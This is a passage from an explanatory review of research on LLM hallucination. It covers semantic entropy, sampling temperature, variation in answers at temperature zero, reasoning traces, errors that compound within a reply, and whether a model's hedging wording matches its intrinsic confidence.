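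Results for larger models are much weaker. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested semantic entropy on seven sets of questions with two OpenAI models. The AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.45 to 0.63 for GPT-4.1-mini. The wrong answers often agreed with each other. For 39% to 99% of the questions that the models answered incorrectly, depending on the set, all the sampled answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is then 0, as it is for a question that a model always answers correctly.

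The way answers were grouped may have created some of this agreement. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and grouped answers with similar embeddings instead of testing for entailment. Two answers that differ only in a year or a digit can have very similar embeddings, so a right answer and a wrong one may end up in the same group.

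The results for GPT-5.4 support this suspicion. A graded version of semantic entropy, which uses the similarities directly instead of sorting answers into groups, did far better on two sets. The table also includes CoCoA, which multiplies the model's uncertainty about one answer by that answer's average difference from the other samples. Unlike semantic entropy, CoCoA can give the answers 1961 and 1971 different scores.

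| Task for GPT-5.4 | Semantic entropy | Graded version | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.580 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.670 |
| Summaries of financial texts | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.694 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.681 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.621 |
| Questions about long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.725 |
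| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.770 |

The grouping is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 on its own benchmark for a version of semantic entropy that did group answers by entailment. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points to another cause, that instruction-tuned models may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain. If post-training sharpens the birth-year probabilities as much as a temperature of 0.5 would, semantic entropy at temperature 1 drops from 1.24 to 0.94, even though the model is no better informed.

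### Disagreement without error

Answers can also fall into different groups when the model is not confabulating. For example, Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

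Extra detail causes the same problem. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked for the capital of Australia, several replies correctly named Canberra and then added invented facts about it. The replies did not entail one another, so the entropy was near its maximum even though almost all of them agreed on the capital. They solved this by reducing each reply to a short final answer before grouping. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had used a looser rule, under which two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other.

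Looser grouping can hide real disagreement between answers. OATML describes how the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers when asked what encephalitis inflames, although only "brain" is right.

Sometimes a question has several right answers. One ambiguous question in Pawar and colleagues' tests is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that varies its answer here may have good information about juries but no way to tell which country the user means.

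### Errors that come back every time

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an answer has a probability of only 0.74, ten random samples will still all give that answer about one time in twenty. Even an answer with a probability close to 1 may be false, and counting answers cannot distinguish such an error from solid knowledge. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls errors that a model repeats across random samples "stubborn" and errors that vary "transient".

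*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that errors that vary with the prompt also do different harm from errors that persist. Varying errors hide the model's uncertainty behind a confident answer, while persistent ones spread misinformation. Measuring uncertainty is a sensible response to the first problem, but it does nothing about a falsehood that the model repeats consistently.

Common misconceptions are an obvious source of errors that a model repeats across samples. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit such misconceptions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 for Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Probes of the same models' activations reached 0.80 to 0.94.

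P(True), which is based on the model's output, did well on three ordinary sets of questions. It reached 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2 7B, about as good as the measure based on activations. Cho and colleagues attribute the weaker results on misconceptions to the model's confidence in its wrong answers. Any measure derived from its output then reflects that confidence rather than whether the answer is correct.

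However, the comparison may exaggerate the probes' advantage. The probes scored right and wrong answers that came with the questions, not answers the models had produced. Semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score, so it can't distinguish the right answer in such a pair from the wrong one. The probes also transferred badly, with AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on other question sets after training on TruthfulQA alone.

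Models seem to repeat misconceptions because they have learned nothing better, but two studies found that they can also repeat a false answer when they have learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) counted a fact as known if a model answered correctly in all six tries, one with greedy decoding and five at temperature 0.5. They then put the same question in a new context. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, two students were taking a test. With greedy decoding, the models now got some of the known facts wrong, and 10% to 40% of these errors counted as certain.

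The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. "Certain" is too strong a word for some of the results, since the threshold for one Mistral model was a probability of 0.5. But about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, which is certain by most standards.

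To test whether the odd contexts caused the errors, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) also tried more natural prompts in *HACK*. The models still got about 4% to 12% of the known facts wrong, even when the prompt merely asked for accuracy. Llama 3.1, for example, correctly named the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Measured by semantic entropy alone, the figures for Mistral were 11% and 20% on the two sets of questions, and 23% and 31% for its instruction-tuned version.

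To check that the models had the relevant knowledge, the researchers shifted the models' activations towards a pattern associated with correct answers. On one set of questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, but less than 8% of the errors on questions that the models had never answered correctly. The certain errors were also more than noise. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, of the certain errors that occurred under at least one of two prompts, 7% to 36% occurred under both, compared with 2% to 13% for random selections of errors.

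*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that over 68% of one class of errors in instruction-tuned models persisted across ten samples. Agreement between samples was almost useless for detecting errors among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516 for two models, because selecting such answers leaves little disagreement to measure. The small probability left for other tokens still carried some sign of error, and its spread gave AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732.

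### Which errors can chance explain?

Chance can explain an error only if the right answer was among those the model might have given. The birth-year example shows how much depends on this:

| Probabilities of 1961, 1963, 1958 and 1971 | True year | Semantic entropy | What the draw decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | 1961 | 1.24 | Whether the answer is right |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 | 1965 | 1.24 | Which wrong year the user reads |
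| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1963 | 0.17 | Almost nothing |

If the true year is 1961, a user who reads 1971 has been unlucky, because the model's most probable answer was right but the draw produced a wrong one. (In a longer reply, the unlucky draw may come earlier, at a word that the rest of the text builds on.) If the true year is 1965, chance explains why the user reads 1971 rather than 1963, but not why the answer is false, because every possible answer was false. Semantic entropy is 1.24 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. If the model gives 1961 a probability of 0.97 when the true year is 1963, the error comes from what the network learned, and drawing again will almost always reproduce it.

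Wrong answers caused purely by unlucky sampling appear to be uncommon on factual questions, at least at low temperatures. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues sorted questions by how many of the six tries were correct before they changed any prompts. Three models were right every time on 31% to 67% of questions and wrong every time on 29% to 64%. Fewer than 6% of questions had a mixture of right and wrong answers. The novelist question, with 1961 as the right answer, would have produced a mixture about nine times out of ten. Even if every answer to the mixed questions had been wrong, those answers would have made up fewer than one in eight of all wrong answers.

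The share would be higher at temperature 1, because five of the six tries used a temperature of 0.5 and the sixth used greedy decoding. A model can also be wrong six times without giving the same wrong answer each time. Many of these failures may resemble the answers about STARD10, which varied randomly among several falsehoods. Such answers are still confabulations, and repeated sampling can still expose them, even though a different draw would not have produced a correct answer.

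The errors on known facts are harder to classify. Llama 3.1 named the Arctic fox under greedy decoding, so random sampling didn't cause the error. But its answer changed when the prompt included an instruction to be accurate, which has no bearing on which animal represents Greenland. The error is therefore arbitrary by Farquhar and colleagues' definition, which covers answers that depend on any irrelevant detail, including the random seed. Their measure varies only the seed, so it can miss errors that depend on the prompt. They suggest extending it by rephrasing the question. The results in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* support this, because most errors that were certain under one prompt were not certain errors under the other.

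## Does the gap close at temperature zero, or when the model reasons first?

With greedy decoding, no user would read 1971 through bad luck. How much accuracy this gains depends on how good the model's probabilities are. Suppose they are calibrated. Over many questions with the same split of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, the top answer is then right 45% of the time, the second 30%, the third 15% and the fourth 10%. Greedy decoding is right 45% of the time. Sampling picks the top answer in 45% of replies, and that answer is right in 45% of those. The other three answers work the same way, so the probability that a sampled answer is right is

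0.45² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.325

Random sampling lowers accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Without it, 55% of answers are still wrong, and a sentence like "She was born in 1961" sounds equally sure whether or not it is correct.

Temperature zero also makes the remaining uncertainty harder to detect. If the model answers 1961 every time, its answer probability under that setting is 1 and its semantic entropy is 0, even though the network still assigns that year a probability of 0.45. A user who asks again to check the answer will get the same one.

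The accuracy lost by sampling instead of using greedy decoding depends on how the probability is spread across the answers. If the probabilities are calibrated and split 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, sampling is right 94% of the time and greedy decoding 97%. If four answers are equally likely, both are right 25% of the time. For calibrated probabilities, the loss is at most p − p², where p is the top probability, so it never exceeds 25 percentage points.

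### When the top answer is wrong

If the novelist was born in 1963, greedy decoding is always wrong and sampling is right 30% of the time. Nobody can choose sampling for this reason on a single question without already knowing the answer. But a model may assign too much probability to its top answer on a class of questions, such as those that invite a common misconception. The table keeps the model's probabilities at 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 and changes only how often each answer is right.

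| Type of question | How often each answer is right | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 45%, 30%, 15%, 10% | 45% | 32.5% |
| Top answer overrated | 20%, 50%, 20%, 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Every candidate wrong | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 0% |

Sampling does better in the second row, but 72% of its answers are still wrong.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, prove a sufficient condition for greedy decoding to be at least as accurate as sampling when a model is miscalibrated. The accuracy of the top answer is at least the model's average confidence in it minus the average calibration error for top answers. The accuracy of sampled answers is at most the model's average confidence in them plus their average calibration error. Greedy decoding is therefore at least as accurate if its average confidence exceeds that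 of sampling by at least the sum of the two errors. In the birth-year example, the confidences are 0.45 and 0.325, so the guarantee holds if the errors add up to no more than 12.5 percentage points. If the errors are larger, either method might be more accurate.

In the proof, "greedy" means choosing the most probable answer, which greedy decoding can miss. The difference matters little for questions about images, where most answers are a single token, but it limits the proof's guarantee for longer replies.

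### What happens when researchers change the temperature

Chen and colleagues tested three small open models on questions about images and charts, comparing greedy decoding with six sampling methods at three temperatures. In 24 of the 27 combinations of model, test and temperature, greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than one standard deviation. They tuned the sampling methods on the same questions they tested on, which should have favoured sampling.

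The one clear exception was LLaVA-1.5, an older model, which scored 35.7% with top-p sampling at temperature 1 and 34.8% with greedy decoding on a test of university-level questions. Its top answers were less well calibrated than those of the other models, as the theory would suggest, but the difference in scores was only about one standard deviation.

The extra errors from sampling were often large. The researchers examined 177 chart questions that a model answered correctly with greedy decoding but incorrectly with top-k sampling. More than half of the wrong numerical answers were off by over 20%, and one reply gave 26,000 instead of 2.6. Only 2.5% of the failures had the same meaning as the right answer.

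Two tests of larger models found almost no effect. For *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), Pan, Lu and colleagues wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources disagree. Mother Teresa's date of birth, for example, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. They counted a recall as complete if the model gave every documented answer and no incorrect one. For four open models, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changed the rate of complete recall by at most 0.46 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant.

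*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used conversations about law, medicine, research papers and programming. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and another model checked whether the source existed and supported the claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if either check failed, so hallucination rates are high even for strong models.

| Study | Model and measure | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
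|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, correct answers about charts | 83.1% | 76.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, correct answers to multiple-choice text questions | 73.2% | 71.2% |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, complete recall | 22.5% | 22.7% |
| Pan and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B, complete recall | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Fan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, hallucinations | 60.0% | 59.6% |
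| Fan and colleagues | GLM-4.7, hallucinations | 77.1% | 77.5% |

The largest study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), ran 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, eight times each, using 172 billion tokens in total. Roig generated the documents from a database of invented facts so that a program could check every answer. Some questions were about people or things that did not appear in the documents, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication.

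Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 (60%) of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. It gave the fewest fabrications in 42 (47%), and one of the three higher temperatures did in the other 48. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase fabrication for most models, but the comparison doesn't support this well. If temperature made no difference, each of the four settings would give the fewest fabrications about a quarter of the time, and temperature zero did so more often than that.

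Temperature usually had a small effect on accuracy. For the shortest documents, the median difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

Temperature had a much clearer effect on endless repetition. With 128,000-token documents, Llama 3.1 8B failed to finish 14% of its replies at temperature zero and 2% at temperature 1. With 200,000-token documents, GLM-4.7 failed to finish 2.6% at temperature zero and 0.05% at temperature 1. Holtzman and colleagues' worry about loops therefore still applies to much newer models when the input is long.

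The small effects on accuracy are compatible with the 12.5-point drop in the birth-year example, where other plausible years are nearly as probable as the top one. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues found that fewer than 6% of questions produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, which suggests that such near-ties are uncommon for factual questions.

These averages also hide changes in individual answers. When the temperature changes, a model could lose 50 right answers and gain 50 others without changing its score. The studies show that temperature barely changes how many errors users see on these tests, but they don't show whether the same users see them.

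Many users can't choose greedy decoding, because recent Gemini and Claude models don't let developers change the temperature. Fan and colleagues could not set it for OpenAI's GPT-5 models either. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A developer using OpenRouter could request temperature zero and receive sampled answers without noticing.

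### Different answers at temperature zero

Temperature zero should give the same answer every time, but in practice it may not. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 cases from US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into five paragraphs, changing the names and including the best arguments for both sides. They then set the temperature to zero and asked three models 20 times which party should win.

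The winner changed at least once on 10.6% of the questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This happened with Gemini even though top-k was set to 1, which leaves only one token to choose from at each step.

The companies don't disclose enough to establish why a model's answers can vary at temperature zero, but rounding is a likely cause. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can vary between servers, or with how busy a server is. A tiny change in the logits can swap two tokens that are almost tied for first place, and the model then continues from a different token.

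Rounding would not change the answer from 1961 to 1963 when their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.30. But a legal analysis of several hundred words has many more places where two possible next words are nearly tied and rounding could decide between them. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme told the models to think step by step, and a legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory analyses found none of them unsound. The analyses differed in how much weight they gave to the arguments.

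These models are old and the researchers chose hard questions, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current models change their answers. The study does show that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee consistency. A temperature of 1 doesn't always produce more variation, either. The researchers put 50 of the questions to o1, which has a fixed temperature of 1 and reasons at length before answering. Its answer changed on 14 of them (28%), which is less often than GPT-4o's did at temperature zero, though the sample is small.

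### One probability before the reasoning, another after it

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The trace is working text, often hidden from the user, that becomes part of the input for the answer.

Suppose a model reasons about the novelist, and its trace settles on 1961 in 45% of runs, 1963 in 30%, 1958 in 15% and 1971 in 10%. Once a trace has settled on a year, the network gives that year a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01.

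| Year | Share of traces that settle on it | Its probability after such a trace | Its probability before any trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.442 |
| 1963 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.298 |
| 1958 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.154 |
| 1971 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.106 |

The probability before the trace is an average over all the traces the model might write. Writing p(r) for the probability of a trace r, and p(a | r) for the probability of answer a after that trace,

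p(a) = Σ p(r) p(a | r)

Averaged over all traces, the probability of 1971 is 0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.106. A user who gets the answer 1971 and checks its token probability will find 0.97. That is the probability of the answer given this particular trace, and it doesn't measure how likely another trace would be to reach the same answer.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, studied whether models can pick numbers at random. A model may already have chosen a number in its reasoning trace before the answer begins, so they switched reasoning off and asked directly for a digit from 0 to 9. OLMo 3 7B Think gave 69% of the probability to the digit 3, while the pretrained version gave each digit between about 6% and 14%. The preference for 3 therefore appeared in post-training, and it cannot be evidence of knowledge, because no digit is more correct than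 another.

A model also can't reliably make its answers follow probabilities it works out while reasoning. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, giving each an equal chance. Strong models could identify the right strategy, but over 1,024 separate requests they neglected at least one server almost completely. An attacker who knew the pattern would have succeeded in 97% to nearly 100% of attempts, compared with 75% if the models had chosen evenly.

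The birth-year table suggests that choosing the final answer greedily would help very little once the trace exists, because the model would still give 1971 in 10% of runs, down from 10.6%. Chen and colleagues sampled the reasoning from Qwen3-VL-Thinking 4B and then decoded the answer greedily. Accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary temperature sampling throughout, rising from 53.2% to 54.4% on the university-level questions, from 80.9% to 81.1% on charts and from 46.1% to 48.3% on a test of visual perception.

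Making the trace greedy as well gave 54.1%, 81.5% and 45.7%, which is no consistent gain. Greedy decoding follows a single trace, which may not lead to the most probable answer. To find that answer, one would have to sample many traces and count the years they end on. In the example, with enough traces, the most common year would almost always be 1961, and it would be right 45% of the time if the probabilities were calibrated.

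Besides moving the random choice earlier, reasoning can help a model recall a fact or notice a mistake, so more of its traces reach the right year. Pan and colleagues found that turning on reasoning raised complete recall by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 13 for GPT-OSS-120B. In Fan and colleagues' legal conversations, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of claims without reasoning and 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting. But it did worse at the medium setting than at the low one (33.5% against 28.8%), and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its ordinary one.

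In small models, reasoning can even remove justified doubt. Sources disagree about whether Frederick Douglass was born in 1817 or 1818. Qwen3.5 2B gave 1818 and mentioned 1817 as a possibility when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it gave only 1818 and added that biographies and official records consistently confirmed it. Pan and colleagues present this as one example of a small overall decline of 0.64 points in that model's complete recall.

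If the model gives an answer a probability near 1 after a reasoning trace, almost every trace may lead to that answer, or this trace may have led there by chance. We can't tell which from one reply, or by asking the model to repeat only its final answer with the old trace still in place. The test has to start again from the question so that the model generates a new trace.

### Errors that later text builds on

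A model can become committed to what it has already written in an ordinary reply, just as it can in a reasoning trace. If a reply gives 1971 as the novelist's year of birth, and her first novel came out in 1995, the model will probably add that she was 24 at the time. The second error follows from the first and doesn't require another unlucky sample. Researchers call this snowballing.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) used Claude with web search to check each claim in long factual answers from open models. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was, by a factor of 1.08 for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 for a model with 8 billion. Hard topics could produce the same pattern, since errors would cluster there anyway. The pattern remained when Chakrabarti counted only answers that contained both supported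 and unsupported claims, but some parts of a topic may still be harder than others.

The paper's numbers show that an unsupported claim raised the rate of further unsupported claims by a larger factor in bigger models, which is narrower than its conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time for the smallest model and 29% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Multiplying these rates by the two factors gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model was therefore more accurate in both situations.

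Chakrabarti repeated the measurement with greedy decoding and at temperature 0.5. In both cases, earlier errors still raised the risk of later ones, and the effect was larger in larger models. An error becomes part of the input whether it came from the most probable token or from an unlucky draw.

Chakrabarti also tried to show that the errors after the first one were avoidable. The system compared a stronger model's token probabilities with those of the model writing the answer. Where the two diverged sharply, it reduced the spread of their disagreement over the possible next tokens while keeping the average disagreement the same. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% across six models. The result is good evidence that a first error does not make later ones inevitable, but weaker evidence about the cause, since the stronger model's knowledge may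 explain part of the improvement. Chakrabarti does not propose the method as a practical remedy.

Semantic entropy was less sensitive to the later errors. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.255 on the first false claim in a run and 0.167 on the false claims that directly followed. Across four model sizes, the drop was 28% to 34%, and there were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones.

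The novelist's age shows how such a drop can arise. The model's uncertainty about her age comes from its uncertainty about her year of birth. If a detector keeps the sentence "She was born in 1971" and resamples only the next claim, the year is fixed, so the model will give her age as 24 almost every time and semantic entropy will be close to 0. If the detector resamples the whole reply, the age will vary with the year among 24, 32, 34 and 37, and semantic entropy will be about 1.24.

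Chakrabarti did not study reasoning traces, so the rates may not apply to them. In a trace, an early error can affect more text, but the model also has room to go back and correct it.

Errors can also persist across replies, because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of its input. In Fan and colleagues' conversations about research papers, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references in later turns, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Hallucinations became more common in later turns for law, medicine and research, but less common in programming, where the questions tended to become narrower. Someone who doubts an answer will learn more by asking again in a new conversation, where the first answer isn't in the input.

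## Does the wording of an answer match how often the model would repeat it?

Few users will check an answer by asking again in a new conversation. But they could judge from the wording of a single reply how much it depended on chance, if "She was born in 1961" meant that the model would almost always give that year and "She may have been born in 1961" meant that it often gives others. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a way to measure how closely a model's wording follows this pattern, and most later work on the subject builds on it.

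### Measuring the match

The measurement compares two numbers for each claim in a reply. One is intrinsic confidence, which is how rarely the model contradicts the claim when asked the same question again. Yona and colleagues sampled 20 more answers to each question, and Google's Gemini Ultra checked each of them against the original claim. For a claim A and k new answers,

conf(A) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict A) / k

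Unlike semantic entropy, this measure ignores differences in detail. "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" don't contradict each other, so neither lowers the model's confidence in the other.

The second number, decisiveness, measures how confident the wording sounds. It is the probability a reader would assign to the claim after seeing only the reply. Gemini Ultra estimated this too, and its scores for phrases such as "highly likely" broadly agreed with a survey of how people interpret them.

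The faithfulness of a reply is 1 minus the average distance between the two numbers, taken over all its claims:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Hedging too much lowers the score as much as hedging too little. In the birth-year example, each year contradicts the other three, so the model's confidence in a year is the probability that it gives that year as its answer.

| Answer | Intrinsic confidence | Score if stated flatly (decisiveness 1) | Score with a strong hedge (decisiveness 0.3) |
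|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 1963 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1958 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 1971 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The flat statement "She was born in 1958" scores 0.15, and adding a strong hedge raises the score to 0.85. A flat statement of the most probable year, 1961, still scores only 0.45, so the mismatch is not confined to unlikely draws. Greedy decoding would raise the average score of flat replies from 0.325 to 0.45, leaving most of the gap.

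The table also shows that a good hedge needn't depend on which year the system draws. If every reply opened with the same strong hedge, the average score would be 0.89. A hedge placed before the year could therefore close most of the gap, provided the network has some information at that point about how uncertain the year will be.

Like answer probability, intrinsic confidence depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the flat answer 1961 scores 0.62. If the new answers also came from greedy decoding, every flat answer would score close to 1 and the test would be uninformative. Yona and colleagues therefore used greedy decoding for the reply and random sampling for the 20 answers they compared it with.

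### With and without instructions to hedge

A simple average over questions would favour models that are usually sure, because a model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average confidence. Yona and colleagues instead sort the answers into ten bands of confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and give the bands equal weight. They call the result cMFG, for conditional mean faithful generation. Under this measure, a model that never hedges scores about 0.5 however much it knows, as long as it has answers in every band.

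Five Gemini and GPT models answered questions about little-known people and films and questions from Google searches. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Yet their answers were not always consistent. On the questions about little-known subjects, the highest average confidence was only about 0.8.

Telling the models to hedge when unsure helped a little. The best scores were 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, but most stayed below 0.6. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and gave others without hedging even though they often contradicted them. The instruction could also change the answer itself. When asked plainly who wrote the film *The Dress*, one model answered Harold Pinter, but when given instructions and examples of hedging, it answered that the writer was "probably Alex van Warmerdam".

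Another prompt told the models to give a less specific answer when unsure. This is often sensible. In the birth-year example, "She was born in the 1960s" has a confidence of 0.75, so stating it without a hedge scores 0.75 instead of 0.45. But cMFG barely moved, because any model that never hedges gets a cMFG of about 0.5, even if it has switched to safer claims.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) puts the usual cMFG of leading models at 0.5 to 0.7.

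*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and 10 sets of questions. Without instructions to hedge, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each model and set of questions raised that range to 0.50 to 0.62.

The researchers then tried "metacognitive" prompts, which describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging language. Across models, these prompts raised the average score by up to 0.30 compared with no instructions. To see which part of the prompt was responsible, they also tested the examples of hedging without the claims about self-awareness. The table gives cMFG on the questions about little-known subjects. Where two figures appear, they come from prompts written by two different models.

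| Model | Simple instruction to hedge | With examples of hedging | With examples and metacognitive claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Roughly half to three-quarters of the improvement came from the examples of hedging alone.

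The rise in these scores from 0.5 towards 1 is a misleading measure of progress, because a model can score above 0.5 even when its wording is unrelated to its confidence. Both papers by Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of such a model, which is right if the model always answers without hedging. But a model that attached the same medium hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, to every answer would score 0.75, because its wording would be 0.25 away from its confidence on average.

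If there are answers in every band, wording unrelated to the model's confidence can score at most 0.75. A higher score therefore shows that the hedges follow the model's confidence to some extent. None of the scores in the table is above 0.75, and a score in that range may show only that the model has stopped sounding certain.

Liu and colleagues also found that two methods for aligning a model's confidence with its accuracy lowered cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29. The lowest scores probably reflect bands that contained few or no answers, because even the worst possible wording would score about 0.25 if every band had answers. The drop therefore may not mean that being accurate about the world conflicts with being faithful to the model's own state.

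Their estimates of confidence are also questionable, because they obtained the 20 comparison answers by beam search instead of random sampling. If two possible openings and four possible birth years for the novelist make eight sentences, a beam search that returned all eight would include each year twice. Every year would then get a confidence of 0.25, whatever its probability.

### Does "possibly" mean the same thing each time?

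Decisiveness measures how a hedge sounds to people, but a model might use hedges in its own way. If a chatbot always wrote "possibly" where most people would write "probably", regular users could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are consistent in this way, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contained it, and they treated sentences without a hedge as another category.

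A phrase predicted confidence fairly well on similar questions but less well on others. For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence in one set of questions differed from the confidence of individual sentences by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on other sets. Different phrases also had similar average confidence. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model.

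The models seemed better at keeping phrases in a consistent order, with rank correlations between sets as high as 0.90, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. A reader can therefore learn much more from whether such a model hedges than from which hedge it chooses.

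They also repeated the test on four models with a metacognitive prompt like the ones in *MetaFaith*. In all four, the average confidence behind different phrases became more similar. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. One would expect this if the prompt made the model hedge more without making it choose its hedges more carefully, and it may explain part of the improvement in cMFG.

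### Reasoning that sounds less sure than it is

In final answers, the usual problem is wording that sounds too sure. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the steps of reasoning traces and often found wording that didn't sound sure enough. They used problems in mathematics, science, law and other subjects, and measured confidence in three ways. The first column of numbers below shows how confident the steps sounded, and the other three show the measured confidence.

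| Model | Decisiveness | Based on hidden states | Based on token probabilities | Based on repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, sounded less sure than it was by every measure. DeepSeek's wording was close to matched on average.

Training on long reasoning traces also made two ordinary models sound more hesitant. On graduate-level questions, Llama 3.1 8B's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46. Its confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 when measured from hidden states and from 0.74 to 0.79 when measured from token probabilities. The new traces contained more self-questioning and correction, but these did not reflect lower confidence.

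These findings are consistent with the studies of final answers, because a model can express doubt in its trace and still answer without hedging. It might write "wait, let me check that" several times and then tell the user "She was born in 1971." If the product hides the trace, the user sees none of that doubt.

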